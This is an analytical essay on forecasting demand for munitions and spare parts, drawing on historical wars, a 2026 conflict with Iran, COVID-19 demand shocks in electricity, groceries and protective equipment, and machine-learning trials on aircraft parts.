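Because past use is a poor guide, planners calculate requirements from war plans. In the United States, intelligence analysts estimate what forces an enemy will have, and regional commanders divide the targets among the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Each service runs combat simulations to estimate how much of each munition it would need to destroy its share. It then adds stocks for forces outside the planned wars and ammunition for training and testing. The Pentagon calls the sum the total munitions requirement.

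The core of the calculation is simple:

missiles needed = targets ÷ (share of missiles that work × chance that a working missile destroys its target)

If a plan assigns 600 targets to one type of missile, 90% of the missiles work, and a working missile destroys its target 75% of the time, the plan requires 600 ÷ (0.9 × 0.75), or about 890 missiles. If better enemy defences cut the 75% to 50%, the requirement rises to about 1,330. If commanders also add 300 targets, it rises to 2,000. If aircraft can then attack half the targets with cheap bombs instead, it falls to 1,000.

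Test firings can supply the reliability figure, but the other inputs are judgements about an enemy and a war that may never happen, and the simulation cannot correct errors in them. The biggest judgement is which war to plan for. After the Cold War, the United States prepared for two short regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea as the notional enemies. CSIS notes that these required far fewer munitions than a war against the Soviet Union.

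### Britain's shell shortage, 1915

The British army based its 1914 ammunition stocks on wartime records from the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. For its main field gun, the 18-pounder, it planned to have about 1,000 rounds per gun in the field and expected factories to supply roughly 500 more over six months, or fewer than three a day. On December 31, 1914, Sir John French, who commanded the army in France, asked for 50 rounds per gun per day. At that rate, the field stock would have lasted 20 days and the factories' six-month output another ten.

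Three was a production plan and 50 was a general's request for more shells, so the gap between them does not compare a forecast with actual use. Guns in France that winter received fewer than ten rounds a day, so the records of their fire are another case of censored demand.

The British army mistakenly based its forecast of ammunition use on the South African war, where it had fought a mobile enemy with few guns. In France it faced trenches, and needed high-explosive shells as well as more shells overall. At the start of the war the 18-pounder gun had only shrapnel shells, which scatter bullets over troops in the open but do little damage to earthworks. The army could not have forecast its demand for high explosive by scaling up its use of shrapnel.

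In May 1915, *The Times* blamed a failed attack at Aubers Ridge on a shortage of shells. The scandal helped bring down the Liberal government, and its successor created a Ministry of Munitions. A better forecast would have helped little unless it had come years earlier, because British factories had little spare capacity and fell far behind on their orders.

The British army fired more shells as supply grew. In the week before the Somme offensive of July 1916, about 1,500 British guns fired some 1.5 million shells, or about 1,000 each. The prewar plan had put the same number in the field for each 18-pounder. Generals designed the bombardment around the supply they expected, so forecasting the 1916 figure would have required forecasting how fast the factories would grow.

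### Israel and its supplier, 1973

Israel won its 1967 war in six days. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, the fighting lasted nearly three weeks, and within days of the attack Israeli leaders asked Washington for ammunition and equipment. An American airlift began on October 14 and delivered about 22,000 tons by mid-November, some of it after the ceasefire.

These figures are weak evidence of how well Israel had forecast its needs. They cover what the United States sent, including tanks and other equipment, and the best-known accounts do not compare Israel's planned daily use with what its guns fired. Governments asking for help in a crisis also have good reason to request more than they may need.

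In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States supplied Israel from its own forces' stocks, a demand that a simulation of American battles would not produce. The war also changed what American officers expected of a future war. Israel and its enemies together had lost more tanks than the US Army kept in Europe, and General William DePuy, who oversaw the rewriting of the Army's doctrine, took this as a warning of what a war with the Soviet Union would be like. He was probably right that a modern armoured battle would use up equipment faster than the Army had assumed, but it is much less certain that loss rates from the Sinai desert would apply in Germany.

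### Artillery in Ukraine since 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American factories made about 14,000 shells a month in 155-millimetre calibre, the standard for Western heavy artillery. In March 2023 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, wrote to European governments that his army was firing about 110,000 of these shells a month. He added that it needed at least 356,400 a month and could fire 594,000 with unlimited supply.

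A model trained on shells fired would learn a demand of 110,000, which was close to what Ukraine's allies could deliver. Ukraine needed more, but how much more is hard to say because Reznikov was asking for ammunition and had reason to choose a large number. Even the lowest of the three figures was nearly eight times prewar American output.

Russian shell use in Ukraine shows how much ammunition use can change within one war. In January 2023 American officials estimated that Russian fire had fallen from about 20,000 rounds a day to about 5,000, while Ukrainian officials put the fall at 60,000 to 20,000. The estimates roughly agree on the proportional drop but differ by a factor of three or four on the level, so nobody outside the Russian army could have checked a forecast of Russian shell use with any precision. The Americans also could not tell whether Russia was rationing shells or had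 changed its tactics. A forecaster would need to know, because if Russia was rationing, its use would rise again when supply recovered.

CSIS explains that after the Cold War the American defence industry reorganized itself for efficient output at peacetime rates and regarded spare capacity as wasteful. The rate of shell production was therefore never a forecast of this war, and it does not show that the United States badly underestimated how many shells a war takes. The expansion that followed did not come from a new estimate of American needs either. In November 2026 GAO published *DOD Munitions*, the public version of a classified audit. According to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026), the auditors found that the Army's push to make more 155-millimetre shells "was not driven by DOD's total munitions requirement" but was a response to shortages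 that aid to allies had made worse.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the main campaign lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on April 7. The Pentagon has not published how many of each munition it used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026), so every count below is an estimate. Most come from CSIS, which bases them on budget documents, past purchases and reported use, according to Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles*. The figure of 1,700 Patriots comes from unnamed US officials.

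| Munition | Estimated use | Estimated share of prewar stock |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | more than 1,000 | about a third |
| JASSM, a cruise missile launched from aircraft | more than 1,000 | about a third |
| Patriot interceptor, used against missiles and aircraft | 1,060 to 1,430 in the 39 days; about 1,700 by August | about two-thirds by November |
| THAAD interceptor, used against ballistic missiles at high altitude | about 200 by late July | about half |

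The counts and the shares come from different dates and do not always match. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace* gives prewar stocks of 3,100 Tomahawks and 4,400 JASSMs. A thousand Tomahawks is indeed about a third of the stock, but a thousand JASSMs is less than a quarter.

Estimates of the cost also differ. The DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report to Congress released in September, puts the cost of the war at $33.4 billion as of June 29, two-thirds of it ($22.3 billion) for expended munitions. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a smaller sum for munitions over a longer period, $21.7 billion through August 1. At another point, the Pentagon put the cost of replacing the munitions it had used at $27.7 billion. The Pentagon did not answer the budget office's questions, so the office had to rely largely on public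 reports, according to Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026).

Interceptors make up $13.1 billion of the budget office's total and cruise missiles $7.3 billion, which leaves about $1.2 billion for everything else. The larger part of the bill therefore depended on how many missiles and drones Iran launched, whereas American planners can choose the targets for Tomahawks themselves.

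Heavy use was confined to a few kinds of weapon. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) counts 5,197 munitions fired by the coalition in the first four days. Of the 35 types it tracked, 21 remained in healthy supply. As with Army parts in 2003, a forecast could have been accurate on average across all types and still very wrong for Patriots.

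### Rates that do not last

Armies often express wartime use as a rate per day, which can lead planners to multiply it by the expected length of the war. But the number of Tomahawk missiles fired in earlier campaigns was not proportional to their length. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), American forces fired 288 in the 42 days of the 1991 Gulf War, 325 in a 70-hour bombing of Iraq in 1998 and 802 in the invasion of 2003.

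| Campaign used as a guide | Tomahawks per day | Forecast for a 39-day war |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 6.9 | about 270 |
| Iraq, 1998 | 111 | about 4,350 |
| Reported use against Iran, 2026 | about 26 | just over 1,000 |

The 1991 rate gives a forecast of about a quarter of reported use. The 1998 rate gives a forecast of more than four times reported use, which exceeds the entire stock by 1,200 missiles. Firing that many would also have been hard, since crews cannot reload the launchers at sea and, by CSIS's estimate, 850 missiles filled about half the launchers then available in the region.

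The 1998 rate is so high because that campaign was little more than the opening phase of an air war. In the first days, the attacker has a long list of fixed targets and faces intact air defences, which favours missiles fired from a distance. As the defences weaken, aircraft can fly closer and drop guided bombs, which according to CSIS match the Tomahawk in accuracy and explosive power but expose the aircraft to more danger. Demand then shifts from missiles to bombs, so a forecast based on each munition's own recent use would be too high for the Tomahawk and too low for the bombs.

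Ammunition use also seems to have fallen as the Iran campaign went on. The Navy fired more than 850 Tomahawks in about the first four weeks, or roughly 30 a day. If the total was a little over 1,000, it fired about 14 a day in the last eleven days. Both totals are minimums from press reports, so the drop by half is only approximate. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, describes the first week or so as extremely intense, with unusually heavy use of expensive long-range weapons.

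Cost estimates suggest the same pattern, though they are less reliable. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* puts the war's cost at $11.3 billion by day 6 and $16.5 billion by day 12, which implies that the average daily cost fell from about $1.9 billion in the first six days to under $0.9 billion in the next six. But CSIS's earlier *$3.7 Billion* estimated that the first 100 hours cost $3.7 billion. Together, the two estimates imply that the war cost more than $4 billion a day on the fifth and sixth days, which is hard to believe. Some of the apparent fall may come from changes in method.

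Extrapolating from the rate of interceptor use in an earlier war can be just as misleading. American forces reportedly fired 150 THAAD interceptors in the Twelve Day War between Israel and Iran in June 2025. At that rate, 39 days of fighting would have used about 490, more than the roughly 450 in stock when the 2026 war began. Axios' *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that about 250 remained in late July, which implies that about 200 had been used in five months. Forces may have fired fewer partly because they knew stocks were low.

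Demand for interceptors also continued after the ceasefire because, according to the inspector general, hostilities were continuing at the end of June. If the estimates for Patriots are right, crews used 27 to 37 a day during the main campaign and two to five a day over the next four months. A model that assumed peacetime demand after the ceasefire would have forecast almost none.

The consumption factor can also drop during a war because people learn, even if the threat stays the same. The US Navy initially used hundreds of its expensive Standard Missiles to defend ships against the Houthis. CSIS reports that this use fell as crews became better at shooting down drones and missiles with cheaper weapons.

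In each of these wars, several location shifts followed the first one. A method that needs six months of data to settle on a new level would not have adjusted before the 39-day campaign against Iran ended. Planners can do better by splitting a war into an opening, a sustained campaign and a tense ceasefire, each with its own rates. They would still have to guess how long each phase lasts, and US Central Command continued to adjust its mission in Iran after the war began.

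### Were the forecasts wrong?

The inspector general's report cites Pentagon officials who said that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". Those shortfalls alone don't prove that planners underestimated how many munitions a war with Iran would use. To find out, an outsider would have to compare the requirement for each munition with the number fired, and the Pentagon keeps both secret. It also judged inventory trends and persistent shortfalls too sensitive for the public version of GAO's audit.

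There are good reasons to doubt that Tomahawks would run short in this war. The Navy entered it with about three times as many as it fired. beSpacific's *Status of key US Munitions* reprints the opening of CSIS's April assessment, which concluded that the United States had enough missiles to continue this war in any plausible scenario. CSIS fears a shortage in a later war, especially one with China. The budget office likewise judged that a shortage would be especially serious against an opponent with many ballistic and cruise missiles.

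The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) cites reports that the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and that a shortage of interceptors persuaded President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July. Trump has said that the country has more munitions than it could ever think of using. If the reports are correct, the stock was too small for at least one operation that commanders had planned, and records of ammunition used will not include what that operation would have required.

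Much of the shortage came from purchasing. Over the past decade the military bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year, so it fired more than ten years' purchases in 39 days. But purchases are budget decisions and can fall well below the forecasts behind them. Many analyses had called for larger stocks before the war, according to CSIS, which argues that munitions compete poorly for money against ships and aircraft that serve visibly for 30 years. Congress had also asked GAO to examine shortfalls before the war, according to *GAO Looks at Munitions Shortfall* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a blog post on naval affairs. Similarly, in 2003 the US Army's forecasts for vehicle parts were too low, and it did not fully fund even those.

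Munitions take two to four years to arrive after the military signs a contract, so a late correction to the forecast would not have changed stocks in time anyway. The Twelve Day War showed how quickly interceptors could be used up, but the larger war followed eight months later. A forecast could have changed the stock of February 2026 only if it had been made, and the purchases funded, by about 2023.

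GAO found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking production and funding to its munitions requirements. Officials told the auditors that without such a plan they can end up reacting to world events. According to John, GAO warned that stocks could stay low or that money could go to munitions the military will have in excess. The risk of excess grows after a war, when the weapons that ran short are the obvious ones to buy.

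The Army has requested 3,203 Patriot interceptors for fiscal 2027, nearly twice the number that American forces had reportedly fired by August. The first should arrive in May 2029. The case for the order is strong because Patriot stocks are low and allies are also waiting for deliveries. The 2026 records can't be used to forecast demand for the anti-ship missiles that would matter most against China, because American forces hardly used them against Iran.

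## Demand forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Outsiders cannot check the Pentagon's munitions forecasts against what its forces fired, but grid operators publish how much electricity people use, often for every half-hour. When governments ordered people to stay at home in the spring of 2020, demand for electricity, groceries and medical gowns changed within days, and the forecasting models' training data included no such conditions. Researchers have measured closely how badly the electricity models performed, but the evidence on groceries and protective equipment is weaker and comes mostly from company statements and government audits.

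### French electricity under lockdown

Electricity is hard to store, so power companies schedule their plants a day ahead to match expected demand. EDF, the main French supplier, forecasts demand with an additive model, which estimates separate effects for temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand, then adds them up. The forecasts are usually wrong by about 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown the error rose to about 5%, and experts had to correct them by hand.

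Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained such a model on data from January 2012 to August 2019. They then compared a fixed version with versions that kept learning. The learning versions multiply each effect by a weight and adjust the weights after every day's result, using a method called a Kalman filter. In the simplest case, with one effect whose value is 1,

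new weight = old weight + gain × (actual load − forecast)

gain = P / (P + σ²)

P measures how unsure the forecaster is about the weight, and σ² is the variance of the random noise in load. After years of stable data, P is small. If P is 1 and σ² is 99, the filter corrects only 1% of each day's error. If the forecaster raises P to 100, the filter corrects about half. Obst and colleagues raised P on the first day of lockdown, which is equivalent to assuming that a structural break had just happened.

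| Method (average error as a share of load) | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model of past load only | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Kalman filter, not told of the break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | same as above | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fixed model adjusted with Italian data | not used | 4.11% | 6.09% |
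| Weighted mixture of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The fixed model's error rose to three and a half times its earlier level. The best adaptive methods had about half that error in the first month and came close to their normal accuracy in the second period. The test makes the adaptive methods look better than they would in real use, because the researchers knew the date of the break and used observed temperatures, where a real forecaster would have had only a weather forecast.

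Learning from new data helped much less over the first two days, reducing the typical error by only 11%, from 3,005 megawatts (MW) for the fixed model to 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter. Data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, cut the error to 1,984 MW. Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had shifted, scaled the shift to the size of French demand and applied it to the French model. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the Italian adjustment was making the forecasts worse.

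The mixture gives more weight to methods that have recently done well. One method in it treated every day as a Saturday, because weekday demand under lockdown resembled Saturday demand. On its own, this method was worse than the fixed model, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. Adding it still cut the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its forecasts were too low when most of the others were too high.

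A mixture of models cannot correct an error that all its members share. If one model forecasts 60,000 MW and another 62,000, any weighted average lies between the two, even if actual load is 52,000. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) remove this limit in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*. They trained seven models on French daily load from 2012 to 2018 and never retrained them. Sixteen correction formulas recombine the seven forecasts and add a constant, adjusting both the combination and the constant each day. Each formula discounts old errors at a different rate, and a final step gives more weight to the formulas and models that have been forecasting well.

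| Method (typical error in MW) | Before lockdown, from January 2019 | Lockdown (56 days) | After, to January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 |
| Mixture of the seven fixed models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| Mixture with corrections | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |
| TabICL | 670 | 2,944 | 687 |
| TabICL with a policy index | 668 | 1,133 | 700 |

TabICL is a large neural network, pretrained on many data tables, that uses past records as examples each time it makes a forecast. Wang and colleagues gave it each new day's load, but a few weeks of lockdown had little effect on its forecasts because the records also held years of ordinary days. It did far better once they added an index of how strict the government's pandemic response was, because the index distinguished lockdown days from the rest. But TabICL could learn what a high index value meant only after some lockdown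 days had passed.

In hindsight, the best speed of forgetting corresponded to a memory of about 1,000 days before lockdown, about 44 days during it, and more than 3,000 days afterwards. No single setting suited both lockdown and the periods around it, so the method runs sixteen at once. But it improved forecasts by less than 0.5% on two other datasets, where the underlying models all made nearly the same errors.

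### A forecasting competition a year later

Goude works for EDF and co-wrote both French studies, so a test that other people designed is a useful check. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to forecast hourly load in an unnamed metropolitan area that used 1,100 MW on average. The test covered 30 days in January and February 2021. Each day the teams received actual load up to 8 a.m. and forecast the next day's load.

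Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* describes a competition in which 239 entrants registered and 20 teams finished. Only nine teams clearly beat a rule that copied demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, had an average error of 10.8 MW, compared with 15.5 MW for the copying rule. All the leading teams updated their forecasts with the latest data.

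*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) reports the errors of models that the winners trained only on pre-2020 data.

| Model (average error in MW) | Fixed, January to February 2020 | Fixed, competition period | Adaptive, speed chosen on data before 2020 | Adaptive, speed chosen on 2020 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past load only | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
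| Additive model | 19.3 | 22.7 | 15.3 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 12.4 |

The two fixed columns cover different months, so the ranking within each matters more than the change between them. Just before the pandemic, the model that used only past load was the worst of the four, and a planner choosing by backtest in February 2020 would have picked the additive model. A year later, the load-only model was the best of the fixed models, while the linear and additive models did worse than copying a recent day's load.

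The last two columns matter for military forecasting because someone has to choose how fast an adaptive model learns. Adaptation cut the linear model's error from 22.8 to 14.9 MW when the learning speed was chosen on ordinary data, and to 11.2 MW when a faster speed was chosen on data from after the break. An army that tunes an adaptive model in peacetime should therefore expect only part of the possible gain.

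Human judgement didn't help during the contest. De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method, and on one day they relied on the single model that had done best over the previous week. Despite daily feedback and expert knowledge, their error was slightly higher than the 10.5 MW they would have had if they had left the first version alone.

### Groceries

The best-known retail case is Instacart, an American company whose shoppers collect customers' orders in ordinary supermarkets. Its machine-learning model predicts whether a shopper will find an item on the shelf, which depends on both demand and deliveries to the store. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that, starting in mid-March 2020, one of the company's metrics fell from 93% to 61%.

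The drop in Vanian's article seems to be in the share of ordered items that shoppers found, though the article presents it as a drop in the model's accuracy. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* reports a drop of about the same size, nearly 30%, in ordered items found, and dates it to the beginning of March. That share also falls when shelves empty, so it doesn't show how often the predictions were wrong. Instacart later wrote that its model had struggled to keep pace and that the gap between predicted and actual availability had grown, but gave no figure for the gap.

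Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* reports that customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes and eggs, that the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month, and that order volume rose 500% in a year.

The company had trained its model on several weeks of data but cut this to at most ten days. It recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and it let retailers cap how many of an item one customer could buy. It also changed the cut-off that determines which items customers see. A new cut-off takes effect at once, while the model needs many new observations before its predictions improve.

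By June 9, after nearly three months, the metric had recovered to about 85%, still eight points short of its earlier level. Stores had restocked, and a stricter cut-off raises the metric by hiding scarce goods, so some of the recovery may not have come from better predictions. Suppose customers order 100 items and shoppers find 60. If the app hides the 40 scarcest and shoppers find 51 of the other 60, the rate rises from 60% to 85%, but customers receive nine fewer items.

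### Protective equipment

Britain's shortage of masks, gloves, aprons and gowns looks much more like a wartime shortage. Its stockpiles were meant for an influenza pandemic. According to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), they held two weeks' worth or less of most items that hospitals and care providers needed, and no gowns. The British army had made a similar mistake before 1914, when it stocked shells for another war like the one in South Africa.

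Estimates of how far demand for personal protective equipment (PPE) rose differ by a factor of more than ten. The BBC's *Covid* (2020) reports that the UK government bought 32 billion items for almost £12.5 billion between February and July 2020, about 25 times the 1.3 billion it bought for £28.9 million in the same months of 2019. But national bodies had distributed only 2.6 billion items by July, twice the number bought in 2019, according to NHS For Sale's *NAO report says UK's 'chaotic' PPE buying cost billions extra*, a campaign site's summary of the National Audit Office report. Full Fact's *The NAO didn't claim there was never a national PPE shortage* (2021) records that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, spoke of demand going up ten times.

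None of these numbers measures what staff needed. The purchases included goods that had not arrived, supply limited the deliveries, and Hancock gave a round number while defending the government's record.

The auditors also found that from March 20 to July 31, 2020, national schemes supplied 80% of the PPE that hospital trusts were estimated to need, but only 10% of the estimated need in social care (summarized in Broughton 2020, *Report on PPE supply during COVID-19 pandemic*). That 10% made up 14% of all the items that national bodies distributed, so the estimated need in social care alone was about 1.4 times the total they gave to everyone. Care providers could also buy from their own suppliers, so they did not necessarily go without the other 90%.

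Scaling up the previous year's purchases would have bought the wrong mix of equipment, and too little of it. The average item cost about 2p in 2019. At 2019 prices, the 2020 purchases would have cost £2.5 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Price of body bags up 1310 per cent*, or about 8p an item. If the two averages cover the same kinds of purchase, the government bought a much more expensive mix of equipment in 2020, even before counting any rise in prices.

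Records of use probably also show censored demand. The health department told a UK Parliament committee that no setting ran out, but organisations representing front-line workers said stocks ran very low and staff reused single-use items.

Most of the emergency orders arrived too late for the first wave, according to the National Audit Office, and higher prices cost about £10 billion. By March 2022 the problem had partly reversed, and the National Audit Office was examining how the department was handling equipment that it could not use as planned.

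### Models whose training data include the pandemic

Training data for today's models usually includes 2020, but that did not protect fixed models of French electricity demand from a later shock. In the winter of 2022–23, after prices soared, demand fell 10% below its historical trend. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on data from January 2013 to the start of September 2022. Over the winter, a fixed additive model and random forests both had errors of 3.5%, compared with 1.8% for the best adaptive method from earlier work and 1.5% for the paper's own method.

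Forecasters normally tune a model on the months just before the test, but Doumèche and colleagues tuned their adaptive model on April and May 2020 because the lockdown had caused a break in demand in those months. Armed forces could do the same with records from a past war, if they have kept them. The competition results suggest that the choice of tuning period can matter a great deal.

It is less clear whether pandemic data harm forecasts for normal times. Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, trained models on data from February 2020 to March 2022 and tested them on the following autumn and winter. Dropping COVID-19 case and death counts from the inputs improved the forecasts of three of the four models by 0.8% to 1.7% and made the fourth's 3.2% worse. They conclude that the models had learned pandemic patterns that no longer held.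 This is plausible, but the effects are too small to establish it. Retraining one of the three improved models with the same settings changed its error by 5%, several times more than dropping the COVID-19 data did. Removing recent electricity load from the best model's inputs raised its error by 36%.

Another approach is to keep the pandemic data and mark them. *Electricity Consumption Forecasting* (2026) covers an educational institute that suspended in-person teaching from March 2020 to April 2022. It adds an input that identifies the pandemic period, so that two years of empty buildings would not distort forecasts for normal years. A similar marker for wartime would let planners keep war records that they now filter out. But the model would learn only what the last war was like, and someone would have to decide when to switch the marker on.

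*Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) tested old models on a single year of patient numbers from after the pandemic, which was too little data to retrain them. No one model was best, and the paper advised retraining as soon as enough data existed.

### How far the pandemic resembles a war

The biggest difference is the speed of feedback. A load forecaster learns the size of an error within a day and can correct the next forecast. Over 56 days of lockdown, the French half-hourly models had 56 new observations for each half-hour of the day. A depot that counts orders by the month would have had two, and the 44-day memory that worked best in lockdown would have covered only one or two monthly counts. Even after correcting its forecast, the depot would still have had to wait out the lead time for new stock.

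Electricity demand also changed less than demand for some military spare parts. It fell by a little over 20% in Spain and Italy, while orders for Abrams track shoes in May 2003 were five times the forecast. National electricity demand is the total used by millions of households and firms, so it is smooth and never zero, unlike demand for most spare parts.

During the pandemic, nobody was trying to make the forecasts fail, and governments announced when lockdowns would start. In war, an enemy may attack fuel depots, or switch from missiles to cheap drones because it knows that interceptors are scarce. The Italian data helped France because the two neighbouring countries imposed nearly the same lockdown a week apart. Armies can study other people's wars, but the match will rarely be as close, and even the adjustment based on Italian data became inaccurate within two months.

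The pandemic's precise figures for forecast error come from electricity, the case least like a war. Electricity records stayed complete, unlike the US Air Force's supply records from the 1991 Gulf War, and because the grid kept running, recorded load equaled demand. Protective equipment had more in common with war, including long lead times, rationing and worried buyers, but its records are too poor for anyone to say how wrong the forecasts were.

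Accuracy recovered partly because demand returned to its old patterns. Without any updates, the fixed model in the study by Wang and colleagues was only 14% less accurate after the first lockdown than before it. Adaptive models in a long war would not have the help of such a return, so they would probably recover more slowly than the electricity models did during the pandemic.

A government that starts a war chooses the date and writes the plan, so its planners can know both in advance. By contrast, nobody at EDF could have known in January 2020 that France would lock down in March, and Obst and colleagues gave their filter the date only afterwards. The advantage disappears if, as in 2003, headquarters does not tell the staff who buy parts what it plans.

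## Machine-learning forecasters and the scarcity of wartime data

The French electricity models could learn from lockdown because they received new data every day. People who build machine-learning models for military parts usually have years of records, but none from wartime. Their models sometimes beat older methods on peacetime demand, but it is unclear whether any of that gain would carry over to a war, and few of the models have been tested in one. DefenseScoop reported in August 2026 that, according to US Air Force officials, most of the service's AI work on maintenance and supply was still largely experimental.

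### Trials on aircraft parts

The Logistics Management Institute, which had earlier shown that sorties and landings predict demand better than flying hours, tried machine learning for the Defense Logistics Agency. In *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning*, Posadas, Kruger and colleagues (2020) examined whether the armed services' maintenance records could improve the agency's forecasts. They chose a unit that supplies electrical power on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter because it ranked second on the Navy's list of parts that most reduced the fleet's readiness.

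The new models did not improve on the agency's existing statistical forecasts, and the best of them consistently predicted too few parts. Posadas and colleagues blame sparse data, since on most days nobody orders a given part.

When demand is sparse, the choice of error measure can push a model towards low forecasts. Suppose units order ten of a part in one month out of five and none in the other four, so that average demand is two a month. A forecast of zero every month misses by two on average. A forecast of two misses by two in four months and by eight in the fifth, an average of 3.2. A model trained to minimize the average miss therefore learns to predict zero, and the depot never buys the part. Averaging the squared errors instead favors the forecast of two, which scores 16 against 20 for the forecast of zero.

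The machine-learning models did better at forecasting repairs, where they beat simple time-series methods. Mechanics work on the unit far more often than they order any single part for it, so repair records have fewer gaps. For follow-up work, Posadas and colleagues recommend forecasting repairs and then multiplying by the average number of parts each kind of repair uses, a method they had not tested. If mechanics do 40 repairs a month and one in ten needs a new bearing, the forecast is four bearings.

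War could change both numbers. The Navy traced the unit's failures partly to electrical loads it was not designed for, and partly to mechanics who removed it by mistake while looking for wiring faults. Combat flying may change the loads. Mechanics in a hurry may remove more good units, or fewer if they have no spares to install. The records include 2011, when Navy fighters flew combat missions over Afghanistan, but the results compare one model or part with another and do not separate combat from training.

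A more successful trial came from Brazil. Almeida (2025), in *Forecasting Intermittent Demand for Aircraft Spare Parts using Machine Learning*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, used ten years of monthly demand for 2,428 parts of the T-27 Tucano, a propeller-driven training aircraft. Almeida compared two machine-learning models with three older methods:

- a 24-month moving average, which the Brazilian Air Force uses now and the US Army used in 2003
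- exponential smoothing
- Croston's method, which estimates separately how often orders come and how large they are

XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones, had the lowest median error. It learned from all the parts together and occasionally predicted a burst of orders in advance, which a method fitted to one part at a time cannot do. Exponential smoothing was the best of the older methods but did about as well as a naive benchmark. The neural network did worse than the other methods because each part had too little history.

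The gain is real for peacetime, but a better score does not guarantee fewer shortages. Almeida's main measure is based on the average miss, which can favour forecasts that are too low, as in the example above. Brazil fought no war in those ten years, so the thesis contains no evidence about wartime demand.

Almeida had more than 250,000 observations, but all of them came from peacetime. A war would affect most of the 2,428 parts at once, so even if the record had included the start of one, the model would have been trained on only one example, repeated across the parts. Data on more parts or more years of peace would make estimates of peacetime demand more precise but would not add examples of wars beginning.

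Decision trees are further limited because they sort cases into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether last month's orders exceeded 120, and give every case in a group the same forecast. Suppose peacetime orders ran between 60 and 140, and months that followed orders above 120 averaged 115. If war raises orders to 500, they still fall in the group above 120, so the forecast is still 115. The peacetime model described earlier, which expects demand to close a fifth of its gap to the old average, would forecast 420.

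Training on many parts together raises the highest demand the trees can forecast, because the data then includes parts that units always order in the hundreds. Programmers can also have the trees forecast the ratio of next month's demand to this month's, but the trees still can't forecast a fivefold increase if no part's demand rose that fast in peacetime.

### Spares packages for the A-10

The US Air Force sends a flying unit to war with a readiness spares package, a kit of parts meant to last 30 days without resupply. It chooses the parts with the Aircraft Sustainability Model, software that the Logistics Management Institute created in the 1970s. According to a summary in Aerospace & Defense Technology (2024), the software predicts how many of each part will fail in 30 days using a Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures occur randomly at a constant rate. It then estimates how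 many aircraft the resulting shortages would ground and lists the purchases that would keep the most aircraft flying for a given budget.

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested several machine-learning models against the Air Force's existing forecasting method on past records of the A-10C. The existing method predicted demand for many parts poorly, while the AI model predicted it better and was much more cost-effective. But the existing method came quite close to the AI model once the researchers updated it with recent data. The Air Force could therefore get much of the benefit without machine learning, by making better use of its records.

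Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI "cannot alleviate the scarcity of wartime data". They do not know whether packages based on peacetime records would be adequate in a war. They add that AI models are bad at estimating very rare events, which may be more common in wartime.

Suppose a part fails twice in 30 days on average in peacetime, and the kit holds four spares. Under the Poisson model, the chance of more than four failures is about 5%. If war doubles the average to four, the chance rises to 37%. Machine learning can establish that the peacetime average is 2.0 rather than 1.6 or 2.5, but it cannot estimate the wartime average from records in which the average was always two.

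Zhang and colleagues suggest making the model err on the high side for parts that rarely fail. If its programmers penalize a missing part nine times as heavily as a surplus one, the model forecasts the quantity that would suffice nine times in ten, which is four for this part. Stocking four is sensible in peacetime, but that kit runs short 37% of the time when the failure rate doubles. The penalty would have to reflect how much worse a war might be, which someone has to judge.

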